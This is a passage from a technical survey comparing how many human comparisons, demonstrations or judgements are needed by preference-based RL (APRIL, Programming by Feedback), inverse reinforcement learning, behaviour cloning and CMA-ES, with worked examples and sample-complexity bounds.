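$$\Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_2,\theta^*)-d(\xi_1,\theta^*)}{\sigma_r}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σᵣ sets how noisy the answers are. With σᵣ = 1, the value in the experiments, the expert picks a fragment that is one unit closer to the target 84% of the time, and one that is two units closer 98% of the time.

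The learner begins with a broad Gaussian distribution over the parameters of the target policy and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer. The updated distribution has no simple formula, so the learner samples policies from it by Monte Carlo simulation. At the end, it returns the most probable sampled policy.

Wilson and colleagues give two ways of using these samples to choose questions. In one, query by disagreement, the learner draws a starting state and two plausible policies, and simulates both policies from that state. If the resulting fragments differ by more than a threshold, it shows them to the expert. Otherwise it draws again and, after a set number of failures, uses the pair that differed most. The threshold also helps spare the expert from judging fragments that look the same.

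The other method, expected belief change, generates a whole set of candidate questions and picks the one whose answer should alter the learner's beliefs the most. For data D and a possible answer y, the score is

$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} P(y\mid D)\int \big|\,P(\theta\mid D)-P(\theta\mid D\cup\{y\})\,\big|\,d\theta.$$

Suppose there are four equally likely policies and the expert makes no mistakes. A question that separates two policies from the other two raises two probabilities from 25% to 50% and lowers two to zero, a total change of 1. A question that separates one policy from the other three has an expected total change of 0.75, and a question on which all four agree changes nothing. An even split is therefore best, as it is with entropy. The method takes about ten times as much computing time as query by disagreement.

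In the experiments, a program simulated the expert, with a hand-designed, near-optimal policy as its target. As a baseline, Wilson and colleagues drew pairs of policies from the initial distribution, ignoring all earlier answers.

| Task | Policy parameters | Steps per fragment | Benefit of choosing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 16 | 10 | Large: 50 questions chosen by expected belief change matched more than 500 random ones |
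| Cart-pole: keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 12 | 10 or 20 | Large |
| Acrobot: swing a two-link robot up into a handstand | 12 | 10 | Slight: 25 random questions were enough |
| Bicycle: stay upright for 30,000 steps | 100 | 300 | Slight |

Wilson and colleagues give two different fragment lengths for cart-pole, and they say in one place that their averages cover 20 runs and in another that they cover 50. A tenfold difference on the mountain car is unlikely to depend on either detail.

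The difference between the tasks comes from how often random policies behave alike. On the mountain car and cart-pole, large regions of the parameter space produce nearly identical behaviour, so a random pair of fragments often gave the expert nothing to distinguish, and later questions repeated earlier ones. On the acrobot, random questions already worked so well that choosing them more carefully could add little. The bicycle falls from most positions whatever the rider does, so fragments from those positions look much the same under every policy. Wilson and colleagues therefore started all fragments close to upright, where good policies are not rare and poor ones are easy to spot. This means people did part of the work of choosing good questions before the learner asked any, and the question count does not include that work.

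Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle. Most of the benefit therefore came from using earlier answers at all, and the extra computation that expected belief change requires added little.

On the mountain car, the method that compares fragments used fifty comparisons and APRIL used fifteen, but APRIL's expert may have had more to watch. Fifty pairs of ten-step fragments come to 1,000 steps, while fifteen APRIL runs can come to 15,000. The experts also judged different things. APRIL's expert needs to judge which outcome is better, while the expert comparing fragments needs some idea of how the task should be done, which is close to the knowledge that a demonstration requires. If two policies are equally good, that expert prefers the one that more closely resembles the target.

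### Allowing for a fallible user

APRIL's slack variables let it tolerate a contradictory answer, but it doesn't estimate how often the expert errs. *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) added such an estimate, and *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) developed the method further. The method keeps APRIL's linear utility on trajectories and its comparisons with the best run so far, but it maintains a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of fitting a single set.

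Let z = ⟨w, u − u′⟩ be the true difference in utility between two runs. The user never errs when |z| is at least δ. Below that, the probability of preferring u is

$$P(\mathbf{u}\succ\mathbf{u}'\mid\mathbf{w},\delta) = \frac12+\frac{z}{2\delta},$$

so two equally good runs get a random answer and mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. The learner doesn't know δ and treats it as uniformly distributed between 0 and a limit M. Averaging over δ gives

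$$P(\mathbf{u}\succ\mathbf{u}'\mid\mathbf{w}) = \frac12+\frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right)\qquad\text{for } 0<|z|<M,$$

and certainty beyond M. The probability of a weight vector is then proportional to the product of these terms over all the answers so far.

M sets how much the learner distrusts the user's answers, with a larger M meaning more distrust. If the preferred run is better by 0.1 under one weight vector and worse by 0.1 under another, the user's answer favours the first vector by about 2 to 1 when M = 1 and by nearly 8 to 1 when M = 0.25. With a larger M, the learner therefore needs more answers to reach the same confidence.

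The method draws a new δ for each answer. With a single fixed value, one unusually bad mistake could rule out a utility that fits all the other answers. A new value each time also allows for users who change their minds, or for several users who take turns.

To choose a question, the learner calculates the expected utility of selection assuming the expert will answer correctly. Akrour and colleagues prove that this assumption overstates the expected utility by at most about M/20. To find a promising policy, the learner samples one weight vector from the distribution and computes the best policy for it. It then keeps only the weights under which that policy would beat the best run so far, averages them, and computes the best policy for the average. Each repetition raises the expected utility of selection or leaves it unchanged, and fewer than ten were enough in the experiments. On the bicycle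 task, CMA-ES did the policy search inside this loop, using the learned utility instead of the expert to score candidates.

Comparing each new run with the best run so far means the user has to watch only one new run per question, but it may exclude the ideal pair. A result about the criterion suggests that the loss is moderate. When there are no mistakes, pairing the run that has the highest expected utility with the best challenger achieves at least 75% of the best possible value. The best run so far is usually close to the run with the highest expected utility, but may not be the same.

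### Counts that look comparable

Programming by Feedback needed very few comparisons, and Akrour and colleagues set two of their results beside those of Wilson and colleagues.

| Task | Comparisons with Programming by Feedback | Comparisons with the method of Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 | about 15 |
| Bicycle | 15 | about 20 |
| Gridworld with 25 states | 30 | not tested |
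| Nao humanoid robot, 13 states | 10 | not tested |
| Nao humanoid robot, 20 states | 24 | not tested |

The Nao had to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand. This took at least ten actions in the larger version and at least five in the smaller one.

The cart-pole figures measure different work. Two comparisons have only four possible patterns of answers, so the user could have told the learner very little. The rest of its information came from recorded data and the features used to describe runs. Before the first question, the learner had used 33,000 recorded transitions to estimate how the cart responds to each action. One of the nine features was centred almost exactly on the balanced position. Once the answers had given that feature the largest weight, the learner could work out by itself how to balance the pole.

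The questions differed as well. The user in the 2014 experiment compared runs of up to 3,000 steps and preferred the one that lasted longer. Three such runs, counting the initial one, total up to 9,000 steps, while Wilson and colleagues' fifteen pairs of ten-step fragments total 300. Wilson and colleagues also drew varied starting states from a distribution that reflected knowledge of the task, and they used a different criterion of success. The seven- or eightfold gap in the number of comparisons is therefore weak evidence about which method uses an answer better.

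On the bicycle task, both teams used a simulator and the gap is smaller, but the learners still had different action sets. The 2014 learner chose continuous actions using a network of 210 weights, while the earlier one chose from five fixed actions. Akrour and colleagues attribute needing fewer questions to learning a utility on trajectories, which had about a fifth as many parameters as the earlier policy.

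In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) later tested their own method on the same 25-state gridworld, with help from Akrour, and it outperformed Programming by Feedback. Their method lets the policy act partly at random and limits how far each update can move it. Each round, it generates ten trajectories and shows the user the one with the highest current utility, without calculating the value of the question. The researchers conclude that complex directed exploration may be unnecessary.

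The tenfold saving on the mountain car does not necessarily contradict that conclusion, because "random" means different things in the two studies. Wilson and colleagues' random questions ignored earlier answers, whereas the random behaviour in the 2016 method varies around a policy that improves with each answer. Wirth and colleagues also fitted the utility differently, so their result cannot isolate the effect of choosing questions. Together, the studies support using past answers to decide what to show next, but there is only weak evidence that a more elaborate criterion saves many further questions.

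### How distrust produces mistakes

In the 2014 gridworld experiment, Akrour and colleagues also varied the simulated user's reliability and the reliability assumed in the learner. They gave the user an error limit of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and set the learner's assumed limit either correctly or too high. The user's actual reliability affected the speed of learning more than the assumed reliability did.

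A user with a true limit of 0.25 made more mistakes when the learner assumed a limit of 1 than when it assumed 0.25, although the user was equally reliable in both cases. The chance of a mistake depends on the question. The noise model gives this user a 12% chance of error when two runs differ by 0.1 in utility, and a 36% chance when they differ by 0.02. A learner that discounts the answers improves slowly and keeps showing mediocre runs that are hard to tell apart, and the resulting mistakes slow it down further. When the learner trusted a reliable user, its runs improved, the questions became easier to answer and the error rate fell quickly.

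The same mechanism makes answers to the first few questions the most error-prone, because the early runs are all bad. This is a problem for any method meant to finish within a few dozen answers, since the early answers make up much of the total.

The finding comes from a program designed to make more errors when the difference in utility is smaller. A user who made mistakes at a constant rate, through inattention for example, would make no more of them on a hard pair than on an easy one. People did make mistakes in the 2013 work, where the researchers themselves taught a small wheeled robot to approach another robot. All five runs reached the goal within five answers. In one, the person misjudged the third comparison and led the robot astray, but the robot recovered one answer later. Five runs are too few to show whether a distrustful learner would have led to more such errors.

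The gridworld tests also never included a learner that trusted the user too much, so they don't show that more trust is always better. This noise model assigns zero probability to an answer that contradicts a difference larger than the assumed limit M. If the user's real limit is higher, one such answer reduces the probability of the true weights to zero, and no later answer can restore it.

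## How many demonstrations does inverse reinforcement learning need?

With a preference learner such as APRIL, the expert answers a new question in every round. Inverse reinforcement learning also works in rounds, but the expert gives all the demonstrations before the first round. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with the method from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004).

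### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1. The return of a policy is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right],$$

where φ(s) lists the features of state s. The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average. The learner doesn't know the weights **w**, but it assumes that their absolute values add up to at most 1. If the feature expectations of two policies are then within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε, whatever the weights. The learner can therefore match the expert's return without finding the expert's reward.

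The algorithm has four steps:

1. Average the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations to estimate the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$, and pick any policy to start with.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin:
$$t = \max_{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\le1}\;\min_j\; \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mu_E-\mu(\pi_j)).$$
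3. Stop if the margin t is no more than ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Every round compares new policies with the same stored vector, so a hundred rounds ask no more of the expert than one.

Suppose a car can drive in the left lane, in the right lane or on the hard shoulder. Each lane has one feature, and the discounted driving time totals 6. The expert spends 4 of this in the left lane and 2 in the right, so $\mu_E$ = (4, 2). The learner's first policy stays on the shoulder, which gives (0, 0). The widest margin is 4.47, with weights in the direction of (4, 2), and the best policy for those weights always drives in the left lane, which gives (6, 0). In the next round the margin falls to 2, and the weights (0, 1) lead to a policy that always drives in the right lane, which gives (0,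 6). The expert's vector lies on the line between the vectors of these last two policies, so the margin is now zero and the learner stops.

If the learner drives in the left lane on two trips out of three and in the right lane on the third, it matches the expert's feature expectations exactly. It therefore earns the same return as the expert under any weights on these two features but, unlike the expert, never changes lanes during a trip.

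A person can test the policies and choose one instead of mixing them. Abbeel and Ng show that the person needs to test at most k + 1 policies, and they chose policies by inspection in their driving experiments. With their 15 features, choosing one of 16 policies could supply up to 4 further bits of information.

### From 12,000 demonstrations to one

The estimate in the first step has a sampling error when drives vary. Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner comes within ε of the expert's return, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

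$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the tolerance ε as a fraction of that maximum. With ten features, a tolerance of 10% and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,000 × ln 400, or 11,983 demonstrations. A tolerance of 1% raises it to about 1.2 million.

In the driving experiments, each demonstration lasted two minutes, so 11,983 of them would have taken about 400 hours. Abbeel and Ng used a single demonstration for each of five driving styles and ran the algorithm for 30 rounds. In the most careful style, the expert spent about 60% of the time in the right-hand lane and never hit another car. The learned policy also spent about 60% of its time there and almost never hit another car. Nobody had specified a true reward, so the experiment could show that the learned policies resembled the expert in features and visible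 style, but it couldn't measure their return.

The bound is so high partly because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows each feature total to vary as much as its range permits. The bound therefore holds even for an expert who stays in the right lane for the whole of half the drives and never enters it on the others. One driver's trips usually vary less than that. If the standard deviation of each total were 5% of its range, a normal approximation would require about 80 demonstrations instead of 11,983.

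The proof also measures error as a Euclidean distance across all ten features, which introduces the factor k. Because the absolute weights add up to at most 1, it would be enough to limit the largest error on any single feature. A learner that did this would need only about eight demonstrations under the same assumption about the drives. That figure is rough and the driver is invented, but it shows that most of the 11,983 comes from guarding against unusually erratic experts.

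Abbeel and Ng also tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. With 64 features, one for each block of cells, the bound at a 10% tolerance is about 100,000 demonstrations, but a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance. A learner that copied the expert in familiar states and acted randomly elsewhere needed far more, because it needed demonstrations that covered many of the 16,384 cells. The IRL learner was given a model of how moves worked and had to learn only the feature weights.

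Inverse reinforcement learning needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng specified which features had non-zero weights. Each of the 64 weights had a 10% chance of being non-zero, so specifying which ones were supplied about 64 × 0.469 bits, or 30 bits. A preference learner would need at least 30 comparisons to get as much information.

### When one demonstration is complete

One demonstration gives the expert's feature expectations exactly if the start state is always the same, the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and every action has only one possible outcome. The start state then determines the rest of the demonstration, so all demonstrations are identical and the feature totals from one equal the expectations. The learner therefore needs only m = 1 demonstration for every ε and δ.

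If a task has no end, the recording has to stop at some point. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, stopping after 459 steps changes the return by at most 1% of its maximum, because later rewards are heavily discounted.

The 2012 mountain car task had a fixed start and no noise, so one drive by a consistent expert gave IRL all the information its first step could use. But a machine could also reproduce that drive without learning anything, by replaying the expert's recorded actions from the same start. The low number of demonstrations is therefore mostly due to the task, and it would not carry over to a version with random starts or noise.

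For example, suppose the car starts from one of two positions with equal chance, and a feature total is 0.2 from the first and 0.6 from the second. The expectation is 0.4, so an estimate from a single demonstration is off by 0.2. With random starts, the learner needs about 384 demonstrations for a 95% chance of an error below 0.02. If the expert could choose where to start, two demonstrations would be enough, one from each position.

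### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Much of the later theory, called adversarial imitation learning, treats IRL as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an adversary chooses the reward under which the expert outperforms that policy the most. The adversary's choice is the second step of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with a more general class of rewards. The main alternative is behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions and needs no reward.

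*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives a bound for cloning a deterministic expert. Suppose the learner considers P candidate policies, the expert's policy is among them, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. If the learner picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, then after n demonstrations it loses at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2P/\delta)}{n}$$

compared with the expert, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a network with 37 two-valued weights, P is $2^{37}$, and a loss of at most 10% of R with δ = 0.05 requires 2,347 demonstrations.

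Earlier bounds also multiplied the loss by the number of steps in an episode, because they added up errors step by step and each error could lead the learner into states that the expert never visited. The newer proof bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in an episode. Longer episodes then need no more demonstrations, provided that the total reward stays within the same range and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. In the experiments, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss on a walking task or an Atari game. They did increase it on a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, because the expert needed a more complex policy for longer sequences.

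Li and colleagues compare cloning with their adversarial method. The table below omits constants and smaller terms. N is the number of candidate rewards, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1.

| Expert | Environment | Demonstrations for cloning | Demonstrations for adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | $\log P/\varepsilon$ | $\log N/\varepsilon$ |
| Deterministic | Random | $\log P/\varepsilon$ | $\sigma^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$ |
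| Random | Either | $\sigma^2\log P/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$ |

Here σ² is the variance of the expert's return or, for cloning, only the part of that variance that comes from the expert's own choice of actions. Both analyses assume that the right answer is among the candidates. The adversarial learner must also interact with the environment and needs a model class that includes the true dynamics.

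Where the rates are the same, the adversarial method needs fewer demonstrations if there are fewer plausible rewards than plausible policies. With only one possible reward, it needs none, because the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Cloning needs fewer when a deterministic expert acts in a random environment and the policy is simple. If a gust of wind pushes the car off course, a cloning learner can still record the correct response. An adversarial learner has to estimate the expert's average return, and needs many drives to average out the effects of the wind.

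With $2^{37}$ policies, 100 rewards and a variance of 0.1, the bounds in the second row of the table are smaller for adversarial imitation at loose tolerances and for cloning at strict ones. After adding back the adversarial method's smaller term, the bounds at ε = 0.1 are about 92 for adversarial imitation and 256 for cloning. At ε = 0.01, they are about 5,100 and 2,600. The two are equal at a tolerance of about 2%, but the omitted constants could move this point, so these values only show how the bounds scale.

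Li and colleagues gave every method 64 demonstrations on three simulated walking tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid, the expert scored 5,885, their adversarial method scored 5,816 and cloning scored 343. On the two easier tasks, cloning reached 79% and 58% of the expert's score, and the adversarial method reached 96% and 90%. Shrinking the reward network made little difference, but shrinking the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer cut the score on one task from 4,170 to 705. This fits the idea that rewards are often simpler than policies. But the number of demonstrations never varied, so the experiment doesn't show how many each method needs.

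Cloning can do much better than this. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) had to make their simulated tasks harder because plain cloning already matched the expert with 25 demonstrations. The simulators and implementations differed, and these differences can matter more than the rate proved in a theorem.

More demonstrations cannot remove the error that arises when no candidate policy matches the expert. This can happen when a human driver reacts to something the learner's sensors do not detect. In a 200-step episode, if the best candidate disagrees with the expert on 0.1% of steps, the general guarantee for simple cloning allows a loss on the order of 200 × 0.001, or 20% of the total reward, even with unlimited data.

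These bounds also don't apply if the environment changes after training. In *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026), the learner compares several policies that fit the demonstrations equally well and abandons a run as soon as they disagree, because the demonstrations then no longer determine what to do. For a deterministic expert, the required number of demonstrations grows as log P/ε². The learner also needs a similar number of recordings of the expert in the new environment, although these can leave out the actions. A reward learner could instead compute a new policy for the new environment, but only if the demonstrations have determined the reward well enough to apply there.

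### What the repeated rounds cost

The rounds that need no expert input can take a lot of computing time and many trial runs. For ten features and a 10% tolerance, Abbeel and Ng's proof gives an upper bound of about 6,900 rounds when the expert's feature expectations are known exactly. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Thirty rounds were enough in the driving simulator, so this bound is as pessimistic as the one on demonstrations.

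A single round can also take a very large number of interactions. Swamy and colleagues prove that on the hardest problems, the number standard IRL needs to get within half the maximum return of the expert grows as $A^T$, where A is the number of actions and T the number of steps. Such a problem is like a combination lock. If there are three possible actions at each step and only one sequence of 20 actions earns any reward, there are about 3.5 billion sequences to try. A cloning learner would avoid this search by copying the expert's 20 actions.

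Swamy and colleagues avoid this search by starting the learner's runs in states from the demonstrations. In the combination-lock example, the learner can begin in the state the expert reached after 19 steps and find the last action in at most three attempts. It then starts one step earlier, already knowing how to finish, and works backwards to the beginning. This takes at most 60 attempts. In general, one version of their method needs a number of interactions per step of the order of

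$$\frac{T^3A^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{PN}{\delta},$$

and repeats the procedure for each of the T steps. The exponential cost has become a polynomial one, with no additional demonstrations.

The method requires a simulator that can start from any recorded state, which a physical car cannot do. It can also produce a less robust policy, because a learner that has practised only from the expert's states may not know how to recover from its own mistakes. Over $T$ steps, an average training error of $\bar\varepsilon$ can therefore reduce the return by up to $\bar\varepsilon T^2$, compared with $\bar\varepsilon T$ for standard IRL. For example, an error of 0.001 over 100 steps could reduce the return by 10 units instead of 0.1.

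Swamy and colleagues therefore also mixed the two kinds of start. They started half of the runs in the expert's states on simulated walking tasks, and all of them on a maze. With 25 demonstrations, their method found good policies in fewer interactions than standard IRL on four of the five tasks. This doesn't show that the learner could learn from fewer demonstrations.

### When the demonstrator is not very good

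Under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations can be neither much worse nor much better than the expert. In one of their five driving styles, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policy did so too. The algorithm cannot distinguish deliberate collisions from the mistakes of a careful but clumsy driver.

An imperfect demonstrator can also increase the number of demonstrations a learner needs. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, analyse a simpler setting in which each task consists of a single choice. The learner sees what the demonstrator chose and knows N possible reward functions, but not which one is correct. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible average reward by at most Δ, the number of demonstrations needed to match the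 demonstrator to within ε is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\log\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

With a perfect demonstrator, only the term in 1/ε remains. The second term dominates once the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds the tolerance.

In their example, only one of two answers is correct, and the demonstrator gives it with probability ½ + 2ε. A learner that must give one answer has to work out which one the demonstrator favours. At ε = 0.05, the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, and the learner needs about 65 demonstrations to identify the correct answer with 95% confidence. At ε = 0.01, the demonstrator is right only 52% of the time, and the learner needs about 1,700.

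If the learner may give two answers and only the better one counts, it can return both and needs no demonstrations at all. Chakraborty and Ma prove that a similar advantage holds in general. With k ≥ 2 answers, the number of demonstrations grows as

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\log N}{\log k}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

however poor the demonstrator is. The learner no longer has to determine which of two similar options is slightly better and only has to include a good one. If the same set of answers must be good enough under all N rewards at once, the rate in 1/ε remains, but the saving from the factor log k can disappear.

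A person or an automatic test still has to pick the best answer. If a test can do this, as with some computer programs, the learner needs less human information overall. If a person has to choose between two answers every time, the learner needs fewer demonstrations in training but one comparison for each use. Abbeel and Ng similarly had a person choose from the policies that their algorithm found. The 2026 result also doesn't cover tasks with many steps, so it gives no count for the mountain car.

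### Doing better than the demonstrator

A learner can outperform its demonstrator if it is given some information about the reward beforehand. Suppose both features in a task are desirable, so neither weight is negative, and the demonstrator's feature expectations are (4, 2). A policy with (5, 3) is better whatever the weights are, so the learner should choose it instead of matching the demonstration.

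The learner can also infer something about the reward from ranked demonstrations. If a mediocre driver records ten drives and ranks them from worst to best, the ranking provides $\log_2 10!$, or about 22 bits, of information. The learner can fit a reward to the ranking and look for a policy that scores higher than all ten drives. For example, if the engine pushes against the car's motion in fewer steps of the better mountain car drives, the learner can try a policy that never pushes against the motion, which may reach the flag sooner than the driver ever did.

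This relies on the pattern continuing beyond the demonstrated range. Suppose the better drives also spent less time on the left-hand slope, with 60 steps in the worst and 30 in the best. A learner that extended this trend to zero would never gather enough speed to reach the top. It could not detect the mistake from ten ranked drives that all used the left-hand slope, but a single comparison between its new run and the best demonstration would be enough.

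## Why does black-box search need so many judgements?

CMA-ES, the third method in the 2012 comparison, has no model of the expert, so a person must judge every candidate that a program cannot score. In *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, Hansen (2016) measures how much work such a search takes by the number of candidates it evaluates.

### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES searches over the policy's n adjustable numbers, such as the 37 weights of the mountain car network. It draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution with a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C. The mean is the centre of the cloud of candidates, σ sets its overall width, and C sets its shape, which can be long in some directions and narrow in others. Each generation has five steps:

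1. Draw λ candidates $x_k = m + \sigma y_k$, where each $y_k$ comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C.
2. Run every candidate and rank the runs from best to worst.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better half of the candidates, with more weight on the higher ranks.
4. Adjust the step size. The algorithm keeps a fading sum of the mean's recent moves. If this sum is longer than unrelated moves would produce, σ grows, and if it is shorter, σ shrinks.
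5. Adapt the covariance matrix so that steps like the successful ones become more likely in the next generation.

The fourth step works because four moves of length 1 in the same direction add up to 4, while four that alternate between opposite directions cancel to zero. Four moves in unrelated directions typically end about 2 from the start. A long sum therefore means fewer, longer moves would have reached the same point.

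With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the basic form of the fifth step is

$$C \leftarrow (1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C + c_1\,pp^\top + c_\mu\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\,y_{i:\lambda}\,y_{i:\lambda}^\top,$$

where μ is the number of selected candidates, $y_{i:\lambda}$ is the step that led to the i-th best one, and p is another fading sum of the mean's moves. The learning rates $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ are small. For 37 weights, Hansen's defaults give about 0.0014 and 0.0033, so one generation replaces only about half a percent of the old matrix.

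Hansen's default population size is

$$\lambda = 4 + \lfloor 3\ln n\rfloor,$$

which gives 14 candidates for the 37 weights of the mountain car policy and 21 for the 397 weights of the cancer policy. With 14 candidates, the best one gets 36% of the weight in the new mean, the second 24% and the seventh about 1%. Only the ranks matter. If every score were ten times as large, the search would proceed exactly as before, so a person who can rank the runs can replace the scoring program.

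### What one ranking costs

Fourteen runs can be ordered in 14! ways, or about 87 billion. Since $\log_2 14! \approx 36.3$, sorting them takes at least 37 comparisons in the worst case. Inserting each run into a sorted list by repeated halving takes at most 41. Sorting 21 runs takes at least 66 in the worst case.

APRIL needed about fifteen comparisons in total. A person ranking candidates for CMA-ES would make more than twice as many comparisons before the algorithm first updated its mean, all of them between candidates drawn from the initial distribution.

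The person could also give a less complete judgement, which provides less information:

| Judgement on 14 runs | Possible outcomes | Most bits it can carry | Bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 14 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Pick the best seven, in no order | 3,432 | 11.7 | 0.8 |
| Pick the best seven and order them | 17.3 million | 24.0 | 1.7 |
| Order all fourteen | 87 billion | 36.3 | 2.6 |

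The third row is enough for the basic update above. Since 2016, Hansen's default version has also used the order of the worse half to narrow the distribution in directions that led to bad runs. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) counts the outcomes of such strategies in the same way, but treats a small number as an advantage because a search with few possible outcomes has less opportunity to overfit its data. This leads to guarantees about performance on new data.

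A search also needs many generations. For $n = 37$ weights, the covariance matrix has 703 independent entries, and Hansen gives the characteristic time for learning it from the selected steps as roughly $n^2/\mu_{\text{eff}}$ generations. With 4.3 as $\mu_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of runs in the weighted average, that is about 320 generations, or 4,500 runs. The policy can improve long before then, because the mean and the step size adapt much faster.

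Even so, progress is slow on the easiest test function, a sum of squares. According to Hansen, the best strategies of this type reduce both their step size and their distance to the optimum by a factor of about 1.28 every n runs, where n is the number of weights. At that rate, a search over 37 weights takes about 340 runs to get ten times closer to the optimum. A person who ranked every generation in full would make about 900 comparisons.

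### Why the count grows with dimension

A better algorithm could reduce that figure, but only to a certain point. Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, prove a limit for every search that learns about its objective through comparisons alone. They assume that the optimum can lie anywhere in the search space, and apply the same counting argument that limits preference learners. If the search must, after k comparisons, name a region that contains the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, and this region fills a share v of the space, then

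$$k \ge \log_2\frac{1}{v} + \log_2(1-\delta).$$

Suppose each of d weights has a fixed range, and the search must find a box around the optimum whose sides are a tenth as long as those ranges. The box fills $10^{-d}$ of the search space, so the search needs at least about 3.32 comparisons per weight. With δ = 0.05, that is at least 123 comparisons for 37 weights and 1,319 for 397. Each additional decimal digit of precision requires about as many again.

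With $d$ weights, one comparison can at best multiply the remaining distance by $2^{-1/d}$, a reduction of 1.9% for 37 weights and 0.17% for 397. On a simple test function, Teytaud and Gelly come within a constant factor of this limit by testing one binary digit of one coordinate at a time. Teytaud and Fournier later tightened the limits in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension* by using a measure of how many distinctions a family of functions can produce.

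Showing more runs at once doesn't remove the problem. If the person only picks the best of λ runs, each round gives at most $\log_2\lambda$ bits. Going from 2 to 16 runs per round could therefore cut the number of rounds to a quarter at best, but each round would have eight times as many runs, so the person would watch at least twice as many in total.

### What noise adds

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, extend the analysis to experts who make mistakes. The search tries to minimise a bowl-shaped function f whose curvature stays between two fixed limits. When it compares points x and y, the answer is correct with probability at least

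$$\frac12+\min\{\delta_0,\ \mu\,|f(x)-f(y)|^{\kappa-1}\},$$

where μ and δ₀ are positive constants (this μ has nothing to do with the population). With κ = 1, the expert is equally reliable on all pairs. With κ = 2, close pairs are harder, as when a person perceives each value with a Gaussian error and picks the one that seems better.

On the hardest such functions, the expected error of any method after T comparisons in n dimensions is at least of the order of

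$$e^{-cT/n}\quad(\kappa=1)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sqrt{n/T}\quad(\kappa=2).$$

An expert who judges close pairs as reliably as distant ones can halve the error with a fixed number of extra answers per dimension. If close pairs are harder to judge, halving the error takes at least four times as many answers in total.

In the proof for κ = 2, the minimum lies at one of at least $2^{n/8}$ corners of a small cube. The functions for different corners differ by at most a small amount g at any point, so each noisy answer gives information only of the order of g² about which corner is correct. Identifying the corner takes information proportional to n, so with T answers, Tg² must be at least of the order of n. If g is smaller than about $\sqrt{n/T}$, T answers are too few to identify the corner.

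A policy's return is rarely bowl-shaped, but bowl-shaped functions are among the easier ones to optimize, and the lower bound also holds for any broader class that contains them. The bound applies to the worst case, though, and a search that needs only one of many satisfactory networks may finish much sooner.

Jamieson and colleagues also give an algorithm that picks a weight at random, uses comparisons to narrow down that weight's best value, and repeats each comparison until a wrong conclusion is unlikely. For κ = 2, its guaranteed error is about n times the lower bound. Going from 37 to 397 weights multiplies the number of comparisons by about 11 in the lower bound and about 1,200 in the guarantee, and the best possible method lies between the two.

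Jamieson and colleagues prove that the same $\sqrt{n/T}$ limit applies when the search receives noisy numerical scores instead of comparisons. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that even with exact scores, the number of evaluations a deterministic search needs on the hardest convex functions grows almost as fast as the square of the dimension, however much computation it does between evaluations.

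### Asking about behaviour or about weights

The counting limit also applies to APRIL, but APRIL needs fewer judgements because it uses them only to learn the expert's utility, which takes less information to specify than the weights. If that utility depends on a single trade-off between speed and fuel, ten well-chosen comparisons can locate the trade-off to within a thousandth of its range. A simulator can then be used to find which values of the 37 weights produce the right mixture, without any further questions to the expert. In a black-box search, the expert's answers must also provide the information about how the weights affect the car.

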